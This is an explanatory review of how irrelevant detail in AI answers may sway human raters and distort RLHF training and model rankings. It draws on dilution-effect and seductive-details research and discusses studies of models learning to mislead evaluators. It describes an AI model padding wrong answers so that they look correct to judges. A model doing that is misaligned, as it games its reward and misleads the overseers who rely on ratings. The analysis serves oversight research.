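# Irrelevant detail in AI explanations as a way of misleading human evaluators

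## What counts as irrelevant detail, and how model answers are judged

An AI model's reply to a question usually contains more than the answer, such as background, definitions, examples, caveats and technical terms. Some of this has no bearing on whether the answer is right, but it can still influence people who judge the reply. Developers and researchers use these judgments to rank models and to train new ones, so if irrelevant detail makes wrong answers look right, it distorts both the rankings and the training.

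### How people judge answers, and where the judgments go

An evaluator (or rater) is a person who judges whether a model's answer is correct or good. The simplest way to collect these judgments is a direct rating. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), three PhD students scored model-written explanations from 1 to 7 on coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. The non-redundancy score penalised irrelevant information, repetition and claims at odds with common sense, so a low score could reflect any of these faults.

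More often the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, which is far easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer reply, which also had the right name. The recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred it for the name, the extra sentences, or both.

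Evaluators may also judge only whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to evaluate a model's answer, using a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for its choice. The evaluators stated their confidence that the model was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could compute the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct.

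Pairwise choices are used to rank models. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks a winner, and the ranking is based on the wins. The same kind of data is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, use it to score new answers, and adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since human labels are expensive, developers often replace the person with an automated judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, in both ranking and training. For Liu and colleagues, the key questions about automated judges are how closely they match human judgment and how their bias affects the models that learn from them.

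Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Training directly optimises only the score. The score approximates human approval, which is an imperfect guide to correctness. One reason, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when those make them less sceptical.

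The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, studies this problem under the name "systematic human error". UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes a model with more knowledge of the task than its raters. The quality of its outputs can be determined in theory, though perhaps not at a glance. Limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning can distort the raters' judgments, which are used to train the model. The agenda also notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and raises the question of whether similar signals exist for AI models. Irrelevant detail is a reason for caution about such signals, because a model can easily add the surface features of expertise to a wrong answer.

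Random errors tend to cancel when enough people rate the same answer, but systematic errors do not. If the same four sentences push a hundred raters toward the wrong verdict, adding a hundred more will only make that verdict look more certain. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this distinction in discussing how to strengthen debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement, limited attention and verification limited by expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

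### Diagnostic information and padding

Legal scholars have a usable definition of irrelevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets it out with two competing hypotheses, H and H′, and a piece of evidence E. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | H′)

that is, the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H′ is true. A ratio above 1 supports H and a ratio below 1 supports H′. At exactly 1 the evidence is irrelevant to the choice between them. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. In the encyclopedia's example the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. Matching hair has a ratio of 40 and an independent DNA match has a ratio of 200, so the odds become 1/1,000 × 40 × 200 = 8, or eight to one in favour of guilt. A further item with a ratio of 1 would leave them at eight.

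For an AI answer, the competing hypotheses are that it is right and that it is wrong. Information is diagnostic if it should change an evaluator's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Non-diagnostic information is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong, so it should not change that estimate. Padding is plausible non-diagnostic material added to an answer for any reason.

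Suppose a company cut all salaries by 20% and raised them by 20% a year later, and someone asks whether everyone is back on their original salary. The correct answer is no. A $50,000 salary falls to $40,000, and a 20% raise on $40,000 adds only $8,000, so the salary ends at $48,000. Here are four versions of a wrong answer.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Short | The 20% rise cancels the 20% cut, so someone who earned $50,000 earns $50,000 again. |
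| Neutral facts | The 20% rise cancels the 20% cut, so someone who earned $50,000 earns $50,000 again. Companies sometimes cut pay in a downturn to avoid layoffs. Many review salaries once a year. Employees usually hear about a change in writing. The new figure then appears on their payslips. |
| Technical language | The 20% rise cancels the 20% cut, so someone who earned $50,000 earns $50,000 again. Economists call the resistance of wages to cuts downward nominal wage rigidity, and some model it with asymmetric adjustment costs. |
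| Buried error | Companies sometimes cut pay in a downturn to avoid layoffs. Many review salaries once a year. The 20% rise cancels the 20% cut, so someone who earned $50,000 earns $50,000 again. Employees usually hear about a change in writing. The new figure then appears on their payslips. |

All four contain the same decisive error. The neutral-facts and buried-error versions even contain the same sentences, in a different order.

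A hurried evaluator might not do the sum but still find "cancels" suspicious. Suppose she starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the model is right, and thinks such a sentence is twelve times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. Her odds should fall to 3 × 1/12 = 1/4, a 20% chance that the answer is right. The sentences about payslips and salary reviews multiply those odds by 1, however many there are. If she would say 20% after reading the short version but says 40% after reading the neutral-facts version, the extra 20 percentage points are unjustified.

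Even when the content of a sentence doesn't help an evaluator judge whether an answer is right, its presence can. If a model pads mostly when its answers are wrong, an evaluator who knows this should trust its padded answers less. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding the same material to right and wrong answers, which makes the material equally likely to appear in either (a likelihood ratio of 1).

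### Hard cases at the edges

Useful context is the hardest thing to distinguish from padding. The encyclopedia's discussion of relevance includes a case called Small Town Murder, in which a witness saw the accused driving to the town before the killing. The prosecution says he was on his way to commit the murder, and the defence says he was visiting his mother. The sighting is equally likely on both stories, so the likelihood ratio is 1, yet any judge would admit it. The usual reply is that evidence can bear on a smaller hypothesis, such as whether he was in town at all, without favouring either side's full story. Similarly, in the salary example, "The cut brought the salary down to $40,000" could just as well open a right answer as a wrong one. But the evaluator needs that number to test the next step, and the two together expose the error. The payslip sentence doesn't help her check the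 answer. A definition of "gross pay" might also be worth including for a novice, but the question is then whether the answer is helpful, not whether it is correct.

A true statement about the wrong question is harder to spot. "Applying the rise first and the cut second would lead to the same final salary" is correct, since $50,000 would go to $60,000 and then to $48,000, but the question wasn't about the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* makes a similar distinction between relevance and materiality. Evidence may make a fact more probable, but a court will still refuse it if that fact has no legal consequence in the case. In many countries a judge may also exclude relevant evidence that would confuse the jurors. Evaluators of AI answers normally have nobody to remove such material for them. The sentence about order is probably more dangerous than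 the one about payslips, because "the same final salary" sounds like support for the wrong conclusion.

False claims are a separate problem, though an irrelevant detail can also be false. Suppose the answer adds that the United States introduced its federal minimum wage in 1958, when the year was 1938. The date is irrelevant, but an evaluator who catches the mistake has learned something about the model's reliability, so the ratio is no longer quite 1. An invented payroll record showing $50,000 would be false evidence for the answer itself. Fact-checking helps against both kinds of false claim, but not against the neutral facts in the table, because they are true.

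Length is a poor guide to whether detail is irrelevant, because a word count cannot distinguish padding from a worked derivation. An answer that works through the arithmetic for ten different salaries is long, but an evaluator can check every line of it against the conclusion. Repetition is the difficult case. If the short answer went on "so nobody has lost anything", that clause would only restate the conclusion. *Legal Probabilism* gives a parallel example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. Once the first recording is known, a matching image from the second adds nothing to the case against the accused. Restatement is padding in the same sense.

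Obscurity depends partly on the reader. "The multipliers compose to 0.96" is hard for many people to understand, but it answers the question, because it means that the final salary is 4% below the original. The sentence about wage rigidity is just as hard to understand and doesn't help answer the question. Whether a sentence counts as padding depends on what a competent reader could learn from it. A rater without the background may be unable to tell which of these sentences is padding, and may give credit to both.

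### What padding could do to an evaluator

Padding could raise the evaluator's rating of the wrong answer about salaries in three ways. First, she may notice the false claim that the percentages cancel but give it too little weight because it is now one sentence among five. Psychologists use the term "dilution effect" for the general tendency of irrelevant information to make judgments less extreme. Second, she may miss the false claim because she skimmed or was focused on the wage theory. Third, the additions may make the whole answer seem better informed, so that she rates it higher regardless of what she thinks of the arithmetic.

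An experiment can separate these effects if it pads correct answers as well as wrong ones. Dilution pulls judgments towards the middle, so padding should raise the ratings of wrong answers and lower those of correct ones. If padding makes evaluators overlook errors, it should raise the ratings of wrong answers only, since correct answers contain no errors to overlook. If padding makes answers seem better, the ratings of both should rise. Asking evaluators to mark the faulty sentence also helps, because someone who marks it and still approves the answer has not missed the error.

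Automated judges can identify an error without penalising it. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) inserted errors that should have lowered an answer's score, then examined cases where the judge scored the damaged answer as highly as the original. The judge's written explanation sometimes identified the error, but too rarely for the explanations to be much help. The experiment tested inserted errors and older language models, so it is not evidence about how padding affects people.

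### Three claims that need different evidence

To test the claim that padding sways evaluators, researchers need to show evaluators the same answer with and without padding, assign the versions at random, and know which answers are correct. Researchers can write the padding themselves rather than have a model produce it, because the claim is about how people respond to padding.

The claim that training produces padding is about models, so testing it requires comparing the same model before and after training. It also requires measuring non-diagnostic content, since an increase in length could come from fuller reasoning. The claim can be true even if the model does not intend to mislead. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human feedback optimises work to appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors resemble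 those that people fail to spot. They expect this even from models that are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

The claim that a model pads its answers in order to mislead is much stronger, and the field's vocabulary can make it sound better established than it is. When Wen and colleagues call a behaviour "unintended", they mean that the developers did not intend it, and "misleading" refers to its effect on human evaluators. Neither word describes a purpose in the model. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) say that to establish purpose, researchers must show a propensity (the model tends to do this without instruction) as well as a capability, run control conditions, and rule out simpler explanations. They use the ape-language research of the 1970s as a warning. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced a "sentence" of 16 signs, which was a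 string of repeated demands for an orange. Early enthusiasts saw such signing as language, but a simpler explanation was that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

A model may also pad its answers simply because padded answers scored well in training. If so, it should pad right and wrong answers alike, wherever padding used to earn reward. It would be evidence of intent to mislead if the model instead padded mainly when it had information that its answer was wrong, and stopped when the evaluator could check. Even that pattern would need controls for difficulty, because the questions a model gets wrong are often harder, and harder questions may draw longer answers regardless of intent.

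## How irrelevant facts weaken relevant evidence

In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published experiments on the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. People predicted a student's grade point average. Those told only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made predictions far from the average. Others were also told facts that people in a pretest had judged completely irrelevant to grades, such as how many plants the student kept. This second group's predictions were closer to the average, sometimes dramatically so.

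Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the grade task with 160 undergraduates and reported the size of the shift. Some students learned only how long a man called Robert studied. Others also learned that his friends thought him honest, that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated one person for more than two months. A fact counted as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a pretest group said it had no value for predicting grades. Fifteen more people confirmed that the facts stayed irrelevant when read together. Details such as occasional tennis might still suggest an average student, which would make a more average prediction sensible, but most of another forty people didn't see the facts that way.

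All the students had instructions to predict 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had no useful information. With study hours alone, their predictions were 0.58 grade points from that average. With the irrelevant facts added, they were 0.32 points from it, so the evidence lost almost half its effect. These students did not expect questions about their answers, unlike others discussed below. In a second task, the students rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. Their ratings were 2.35 points from the average, but only 1.45 points from it when they also read that the patient liked telling jokes or had hurt his back skiing.

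Those comparisons had 20 people per group, and the grade result now looks doubtful. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) ran a GPA study of 796 participants, preregistered so that the plan was fixed in advance, and did not find the basic effect. For this task, the larger study deserves more weight than the older ones, and the "almost half" figure shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings. The evidence for dilution therefore has to come mainly from other kinds of judgment.

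### Bayes' rule and averaging

Nobody can say what Robert's grades should have been, so the grade task can't show which group judged better, but a task with beads has a correct answer to compare judgments with. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe such an experiment by Shanteau (1975). One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, replacing each before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. One sequence was white, white, white, red, white, red. The average estimate was 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six.

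A white bead is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly white box as from the other, and a red bead 3/7 times as likely. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 after two white beads, or a probability of about 84%. Each later pair contains one white and one red bead, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3 × 3/7 = 1 and the estimate should stay at 84%. Participants' estimates started too low and fell further after the neutral pairs.

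An averaging model predicts a fall of this kind:

J = Σ(w·s) / Σw

Here s is the belief that one item would support by itself, w is the weight the person gives that item, and J is the overall judgment. A neutral item has a middling s but still adds its weight to the bottom of the fraction, so it pulls J towards the middle. If each white bead counts as 0.7 and each red one as 0.3, with equal weights, the model gives 70%, 60% and 57% for the three estimates. People's first estimate was almost exactly 70%, but their later ones fell more slowly than the model's.

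Suppose an AI answer contains one piece of evidence about its correctness. If that evidence would justify a belief of 0.9 that the answer is right, adding three neutral sentences, each at 0.5, lowers the average to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.60. If the evidence is an error that would justify a belief of 0.1, adding the same three sentences raises the average to 0.40. The table assumes even starting odds and equal weights.

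| Neutral sentences added | Sign of correctness, Bayes' rule | Sign of correctness, averaging | Sign of error, Bayes' rule | Sign of error, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The first few neutral sentences cause most of the change, but its size also depends on the weights. If the evaluator gives each neutral sentence a fifth of the weight of the real evidence, three of them move the judgments only to 0.75 and 0.25. If the neutral sentences get zero weight, averaging gives the same result as Bayes' rule here. It therefore matters whether people can give a sentence no weight at all once they have read it.

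Averaging also gives the wrong answer when evidence is weak but relevant. Hotaling and colleagues adapt a legal example in which one witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank, and a second saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second witness's account rules out many other people, so belief in Smith's guilt should rise, but it usually falls. If the first account supports a belief of 0.9 and the second 0.6, and the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined belief of 0.93, while a plain average gives 0.75.

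Averaging explains only part of the effect, however. In *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (2013), Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues had 19 students decide which of two families a face belonged to. The researchers separately varied how strongly the top and bottom halves resembled each family. Adding a weak half to a strong half that favoured the same family made students less accurate than the strong half alone, which a simple Bayesian model can't explain. But students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, which averaging wouldn't predict, since the average of two equal items is no stronger than either. The researchers proposed a mixed model in which a viewer keeps sampling evidence, sometimes from one half and sometimes from the whole face, until there is enough to decide.

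### What dilution would do to ratings of AI answers

If evaluators treat an answer's sentences the way those participants treated beads, padding should make bad answers look better and good answers look worse. This is an inference, since none of the experiments in this section used AI answers.

Some evidence suggests that dilution works in both directions. In Tetlock and Boettger's tasks, whether the relevant evidence pointed above or below the average made no reliable difference to the effect. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) tested judgments of moral character in four studies with 2,535 participants in total. Irrelevant information made people's verdicts on bad actors less harsh and their verdicts on good actors less favourable. The researchers ruled out the explanation that the extra details made the actors seem more human. The effect was more robust for bad actors.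 If that carried over to AI answers, padding would make bad answers look better more reliably than it made good ones look worse, though judging a person's character is very different from judging whether a sum is correct.

A shift towards the middle doesn't always change the verdict, since a wrong answer that rises from 0.10 to 0.40 is still below Wen and colleagues' 50% threshold for approval. Dilution could raise the false positive rate in other ways, and the most worrying involves an evaluator who already trusts the model. The evaluator in the salary example began with 3 to 1 odds, or 75%, that the model was right, and the short wrong answer should have brought her down to 20%. A sentence about payslips, read by itself, would leave her at 75%, so it enters the average as 0.75. Averaging the 20% with four such sentences gives (0.20 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.64, and she now accepts the wrong answer.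 If evaluators average in this way, the more they already trust the AI system, the more padding raises their confidence in its wrong answers.

Neutral material may also make people guess. In *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024) showed people a flickering grid and asked whether it held more blue or more orange pixels. Up to half of the pixels were white, which had no bearing on the question. As the share of white pixels grew, people became less confident and less accurate, and they made their errors faster. The result fits a theory in which the mind keeps one tally for each option and a third for evidence that favours neither, and guesses if the third reaches its limit first. An evaluator with three minutes to read a page of neutral sentences could plausibly end up guessing too, though judging pixel colours is very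 different from reading prose.

Suppose raters score each answer by how confident they are that it is correct, as in the table, and a model is right 80% of the time. Adding three neutral sentences to every answer gains 0.3 points on the 20% that are wrong and loses 0.3 on the 80% that are right, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. If dilution were the only effect of padding, training would therefore discourage the model from padding everything and reward it for padding only the answers that were likely to be wrong. If training makes a mostly accurate model pad all its answers, padding must also raise scores in some other way, such as by appealing to a general liking for longer or more learned-looking replies.

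In a pairwise comparison, padding the right answer and the wrong one equally still leaves the right one ahead, at 0.60 against 0.40, but it shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. Carelessness or disagreement among raters will then flip the preference more often.

Consumer research has found some exceptions, in which irrelevant information itself changes people's preferences. Simonson, Nowlis and Simonson (1993), in *The effect of irrelevant preference arguments on consumer choice*, found in two studies that people were less likely to choose a product after learning another shopper's reason for liking it, if that reason didn't apply to them. An irrelevant reason for rejecting the product could make them more likely to choose it. *Positively useless*, a series of studies of online reviews, found that adding an irrelevant review to positive ones strengthened people's preference for a product, but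 only if the irrelevant review carried a negative label such as a one-star rating. A weak complaint may suggest that there is nothing worse to complain about. An irrelevant caveat in an AI answer, such as a warning that the salary calculation ignores overtime, might work the same way. Unlike dilution, this effect could raise confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Why irrelevant facts have this effect

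Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the disagreement matters here because the rival explanations make different predictions about which kinds of padding will mislead.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained dilution in terms of similarity. On their account, people predict by judging how closely a person resembles a typical case of each outcome. Shared features increase the resemblance and unshared ones reduce it. Someone who studies 3 hours a week resembles a typical failing student less closely if they are also described as playing tennis and keeping plants, so people predict failure less strongly.

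If people judge by resemblance, an irrelevant detail that fits the category shouldn't weaken their predictions. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, varied how typical the irrelevant details were of the category in two experiments. Depending on the details, predictions became weaker, stayed the same or became stronger. Plain averaging can't easily account for that, because a neutral detail should pull a prediction towards the middle whether it is typical or not. Averaging explains the bead results better than resemblance does. Four white beads and two red ones look more like a draw from the 70/30 box than two white beads do, so resemblance gives no obvious reason for belief to fall. Perhaps people judge other people by resemblance but use something closer to averaging when they judge numbers.

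The similarity account complicates the prediction about AI answers. An evaluator may expect a correct answer to include definitions, some background and a few technical terms. Padding of this kind would make any answer, right or wrong, look more like a correct one. Only padding that looked out of place would count against a good answer. In the salary example, the payslip sentences might weaken the answer, while the sentence about wage rigidity might make it more convincing.

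A third explanation is that people in conversation normally assume whatever they are told is relevant, so when an experimenter mentions Robert's tennis, they look for a reason. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave participants favorable or unfavorable information about a product, with or without irrelevant additions. The additions weakened the effect of the relevant information as usual, but not among the half of participants who had read a warning, before the sales scenario, that some of the information might not be relevant to their task.

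Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to stop participants from treating the information as something the experimenter was telling them. Participants read about a killing in Paris, estimated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim, and estimated it again after further information. The relevant information was that the defendant had threatened the victim several times, and the irrelevant information was that he walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. In one version witnesses supplied both kinds of information, and in the other it was simply added to the enquiry. The final sample was 185 participants, after the researchers excluded people who had rushed.

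| Information read | Average belief before | Average belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, no named source | 60.7% | 69.9% |
| Threats and clothing, no named source | 64.4% | 69.2% |
| Threats, from a witness | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Threats and clothing, from two witnesses | 62.7% | 61.3% |

The threats raised less suspicion when they were presented with the clothing. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the earlier results did not depend on conversation. This conclusion seems too strong, because people may well assume that a court, like an experimenter, brings up a witness for a reason. The witness who described the clothing was also a drug user with a paranoid disorder, while a trusted social worker described the threats, so the last row mixes the effects of irrelevance and unreliability.

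In their second study, 100 participants now estimated how convinced a jury would be, and the researchers varied which witness gave which evidence. When the social worker reported the threats, the drug user's remarks about clothing lowered the estimate from 71.6% to 63.8%. When the drug user reported the threats and the social worker described the clothing, there was no significant change. The researchers suggest that dilution does not occur when the irrelevant information comes from a reliable source. But in that version the threats had not raised the estimate, which fell from 64.2% to 56.1%, so there was no rise to dilute. One participant in the other version thought the prosecution would lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantive to say. This participant was judging whoever chose the evidence, and evaluators could judge a model that pads its explanations in the same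 way.

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2004), Kemmelmeier asked whether sorting information by relevance removes the dilution effect. In 2007, Kemmelmeier objected to the conversational account on different grounds, noting that dilution also occurs in financial audits, where auditors can't assume the client is trying to be helpful because the client may be deceiving them. This is probably the closest parallel to checking an AI answer, where the checker also shouldn't assume that every sentence is there to inform.

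Alternatively, irrelevant facts may have very little effect, and people may misjudge the relevant evidence when they see it alone. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with objectively correct answers and found the usual gap between judgments made with and without irrelevant evidence. But people were fairly accurate when they saw both kinds of evidence, and overestimated the strength of the relevant evidence when they saw only that. The explanation that best fit the results was that people fill in the missing evidence themselves, in a biased way.

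In Shanteau's bead task, people made the opposite error. They underestimated the evidence from the two white beads, and adding neutral beads made their estimates worse. Both results can be correct for their own tasks, so a gap between ratings of short and padded answers doesn't show which ratings are wrong. If evaluators are too harsh on a short answer with one suspicious phrase, a milder rating of the padded version could be more accurate. To find out, a researcher would need to know how often answers containing such a phrase are right.

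### Recognising irrelevance and trying harder

Noticing that a sentence is irrelevant may not be enough to make a reader ignore it. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, studied people judging whether a product would deliver a benefit they wanted. Irrelevant product information systematically weakened their belief that it would, and continued to do so after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. In terms of the averaging model, people can still give some weight to an item they have judged irrelevant.

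This is hard for the conversational explanation to account for, because someone who has admitted that a fact is irrelevant no longer needs to look for its point. It also seems to conflict with Igou and Bless's finding that doubts about relevance removed the effect. Timing may partly explain the difference. A warning before reading could change how people take in each fact, while recognising irrelevance later may not undo an impression they have already formed. But the two studies differed in other ways too, so this is a guess.

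Tetlock and Boettger's main finding was that irrelevant facts can weaken relevant evidence even more when people have to answer for their judgments. Before seeing any evidence, half of their students were told that they would have to discuss their impressions in an interview, and were asked for permission to tape it. The other half were promised complete confidentiality. The figures are average distances from the neutral prediction.

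| Task and group | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant facts | With further relevant facts pointing the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Child abuse, confidential | 2.35 | 1.45 | 2.65 |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 3.65 |

In both tasks, adding irrelevant facts moved the accountable students' predictions about four-fifths of the way back to the average. Caution alone can't explain this. If these students had only been afraid of defending a bold prediction, they should have stayed near the average whichever facts they saw. But their predictions were as bold as the other students' when they saw only relevant facts, and bolder when they saw more relevant facts.

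The students' written thoughts suggest that accountability increased dilution because accountable students worked hard to find a use for every detail. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that occasional sport showed energy, which would help. Coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how many perspectives they considered and connected. Among students who had read irrelevant facts, higher scores went with more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). Adjusting for these scores weakened the link between accountability and dilution without removing it, so elaborate thinking is probably only part of the cause.

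An AI developer might ask raters to justify their scores in the hope that they will read more carefully. This could help if the answer contains several real clues, just as accountability helped Tetlock and Boettger's students make more of additional relevant evidence. But if the answer contains one clue and a lot of padding, a conscientious rater may start to treat the padding as significant. Accountability made the students think more about the facts, but it didn't make them better at telling which ones mattered. Asking raters to consider the opposite conclusion is a more specific request and might work differently.

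### How closely these tasks resemble judging an AI answer

Evaluators most resemble Shanteau's participants when they can't check an answer directly and have to rely on clues. A rater with three minutes and an unfamiliar subject may have to combine a suspicious phrase, a plausible citation and a general sense of the model's reliability. Shanteau's participants also had to combine evidence, but theirs came from beads, and the correct way to combine it was known.

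Dilution is much weaker when one fact is conclusive. Robert's study hours only make some grades more likely than others, but a rater who works out that the salary ends at $48,000 has proof that the answer is wrong. The payslip sentences should then make no difference, unless the rater distrusts the calculation. Dilution should matter least for short calculations and most for subjects like medical or legal advice, where an ordinary rater rarely has conclusive evidence.

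Participants in the experiments also receive their evidence in separate, readable pieces. Someone evaluating an AI answer has to find the evidence first, and a wrong step may look like any other sentence. If padding makes her miss that step, the padding hasn't diluted the evidence, because she never weighed it.

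## How interesting but irrelevant details impair comprehension

Educational psychologists have studied how irrelevant material affects learning, mostly by testing what students learn from science texts with and without it. They use the term "seductive details" for interesting material that is irrelevant to what the reader is trying to learn.

The research began when Garner, Gillingham and White (1989), in *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children*, gave twenty adults three paragraphs about insects. For half of them, each paragraph also contained an interesting but unimportant sentence, such as one about the click beetle, which makes a noise as it flips itself upright. The adults then listed the important information. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, report that 93% of the readers without the extra sentences listed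 all the main ideas, against 43% of the readers with them. With ten readers in each group, those percentages can't be shares of readers, so they are probably shares of the main ideas (28 and 13 out of 30). The drop is large either way, but the experiment was tiny, and a follow-up with seventh-graders found no drop in recall of the main ideas.

### The lightning experiments

The best-known experiments are the four in Harp and Mayer's *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), which used a text on how lightning forms. Johnston's *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts* (2002) reports that the basic version had 550 words and the other version added about 150 words of interesting details. The basic text explained lightning as a chain of causes. Warm, moist air rises and cools into a cloud, and the top of the cloud freezes. Falling ice collides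 with rising water droplets, which separates the electrical charges, and negative charge rushes to the ground. Mayer's *Cognitive Theory and the Design of Multimedia Instruction* (2002) gives examples of such details from a later version of the lesson, including a story about lightning striking a football player.

Students read one version and wrote down everything they could remember, and the researchers counted how many steps of the chain each student included. The students also tried to solve problems that the text didn't answer directly, such as why there might be clouds in the sky but no lightning. They earned a point for each acceptable answer, for example that the top of the cloud was not above the freezing level. In all four experiments, students who had read the details recalled fewer steps and produced fewer solutions. Mayer reports a median gap in problem-solving of 0.82 standard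 deviations across four later comparisons, which used narrated lessons on lightning or brakes, although some of the added material in those lessons was music or video.

The problem-solving scores matter more here than the recall scores. An evaluator usually has the answer in front of her and doesn't need to remember it, but she does need to understand how its steps fit together.

### Why the details do harm

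Harp and Mayer considered three explanations and changed the text in ways that should have reduced the harm if each was correct.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The reader attends to the details instead of the main steps | Highlighting the main steps, or stating the learning objectives | No improvement |
| Disruption | The details separate one step from the next, so the reader doesn't connect them | Numbering the steps, or moving all the details to the start | No improvement |
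| Diversion | The details bring the wrong topic to mind, and the reader organises the text around it | Moving all the details to the end | The harm disappeared |

They concluded that diversion was the cause. A reader who reads about several dramatic lightning strikes may start to treat a text about the causes of lightning as an account of its effects.

Johnston objected that Harp and Mayer had not measured attention and so could not rule out distraction. He timed students as they read a similar text one sentence at a time. Students whose text contained interesting details read the important sentences around them faster, at 301 milliseconds per syllable against 362 for students without details. This supports distraction, but the gap fell just short of statistical significance in the comparison between students, and it did not reappear in a second experiment, where students expected only to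 recognise sentences later. Johnson, Braasch and Kreuz also timed readers in *Detrimental Effects of Seductive Details on Multiple Text Inference Generation*. If details cause disruption, people should slow down just after one as they try to return to the main line of thought, but the slowing was not significant.

*The impact of seductive details and signaling on analogical transfer* provides some further support for diversion. In it, 73 trainee teachers studied principles of good feedback and then reflected on a classroom story. Irrelevant details in the story made them about half a standard deviation worse at applying the principles, and highlighting the important text did not help.

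Evidence on where the details appear gives less support to the diversion hypothesis. In *Effects of Seductive Details on Multimedia Learning* (2014), 78 pupils at a Chinese middle school recalled fewer main ideas whether the details came first or last. *Seductive details*, a summary from Australian Catholic University, reports that in a 2020 meta-analysis the harm was especially large when the details came at the end. Harp and Mayer's result is therefore weak evidence that padding after the main argument is safe.

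The three explanations are compatible, and each describes a different way to miss the error in the salary example. A distracted evaluator reads the sentence about the 20% rise too quickly. With disruption, she understands the cut and the rise separately but doesn't connect them, so she never asks what the second 20% is a percentage of. With diversion, she takes the answer to be about how companies handle pay and judges whether it sounds sensible as an account of that. The diversion explanation also predicts that she will miss more errors in the buried-error version, which opens with background, than in the neutral-facts version.

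### How large the effect is

Results vary between experiments. Tislar and Steelman describe a 2012 meta-analysis by Rey in which 11 of 39 studies supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. On average, the details were still harmful, especially for problem-solving. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), in *Keep it Coherent*, combined 68 results from 58 papers, with 7,521 participants, and found an average effect of g = −0.33. Here g is the average score with details minus the average score without them, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The most recent estimate, from *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 analysis of 177 effects from 50 studies, is about half as large, at g = −0.16. This analysis uses a multilevel method to account for the dependence between results from the same study.

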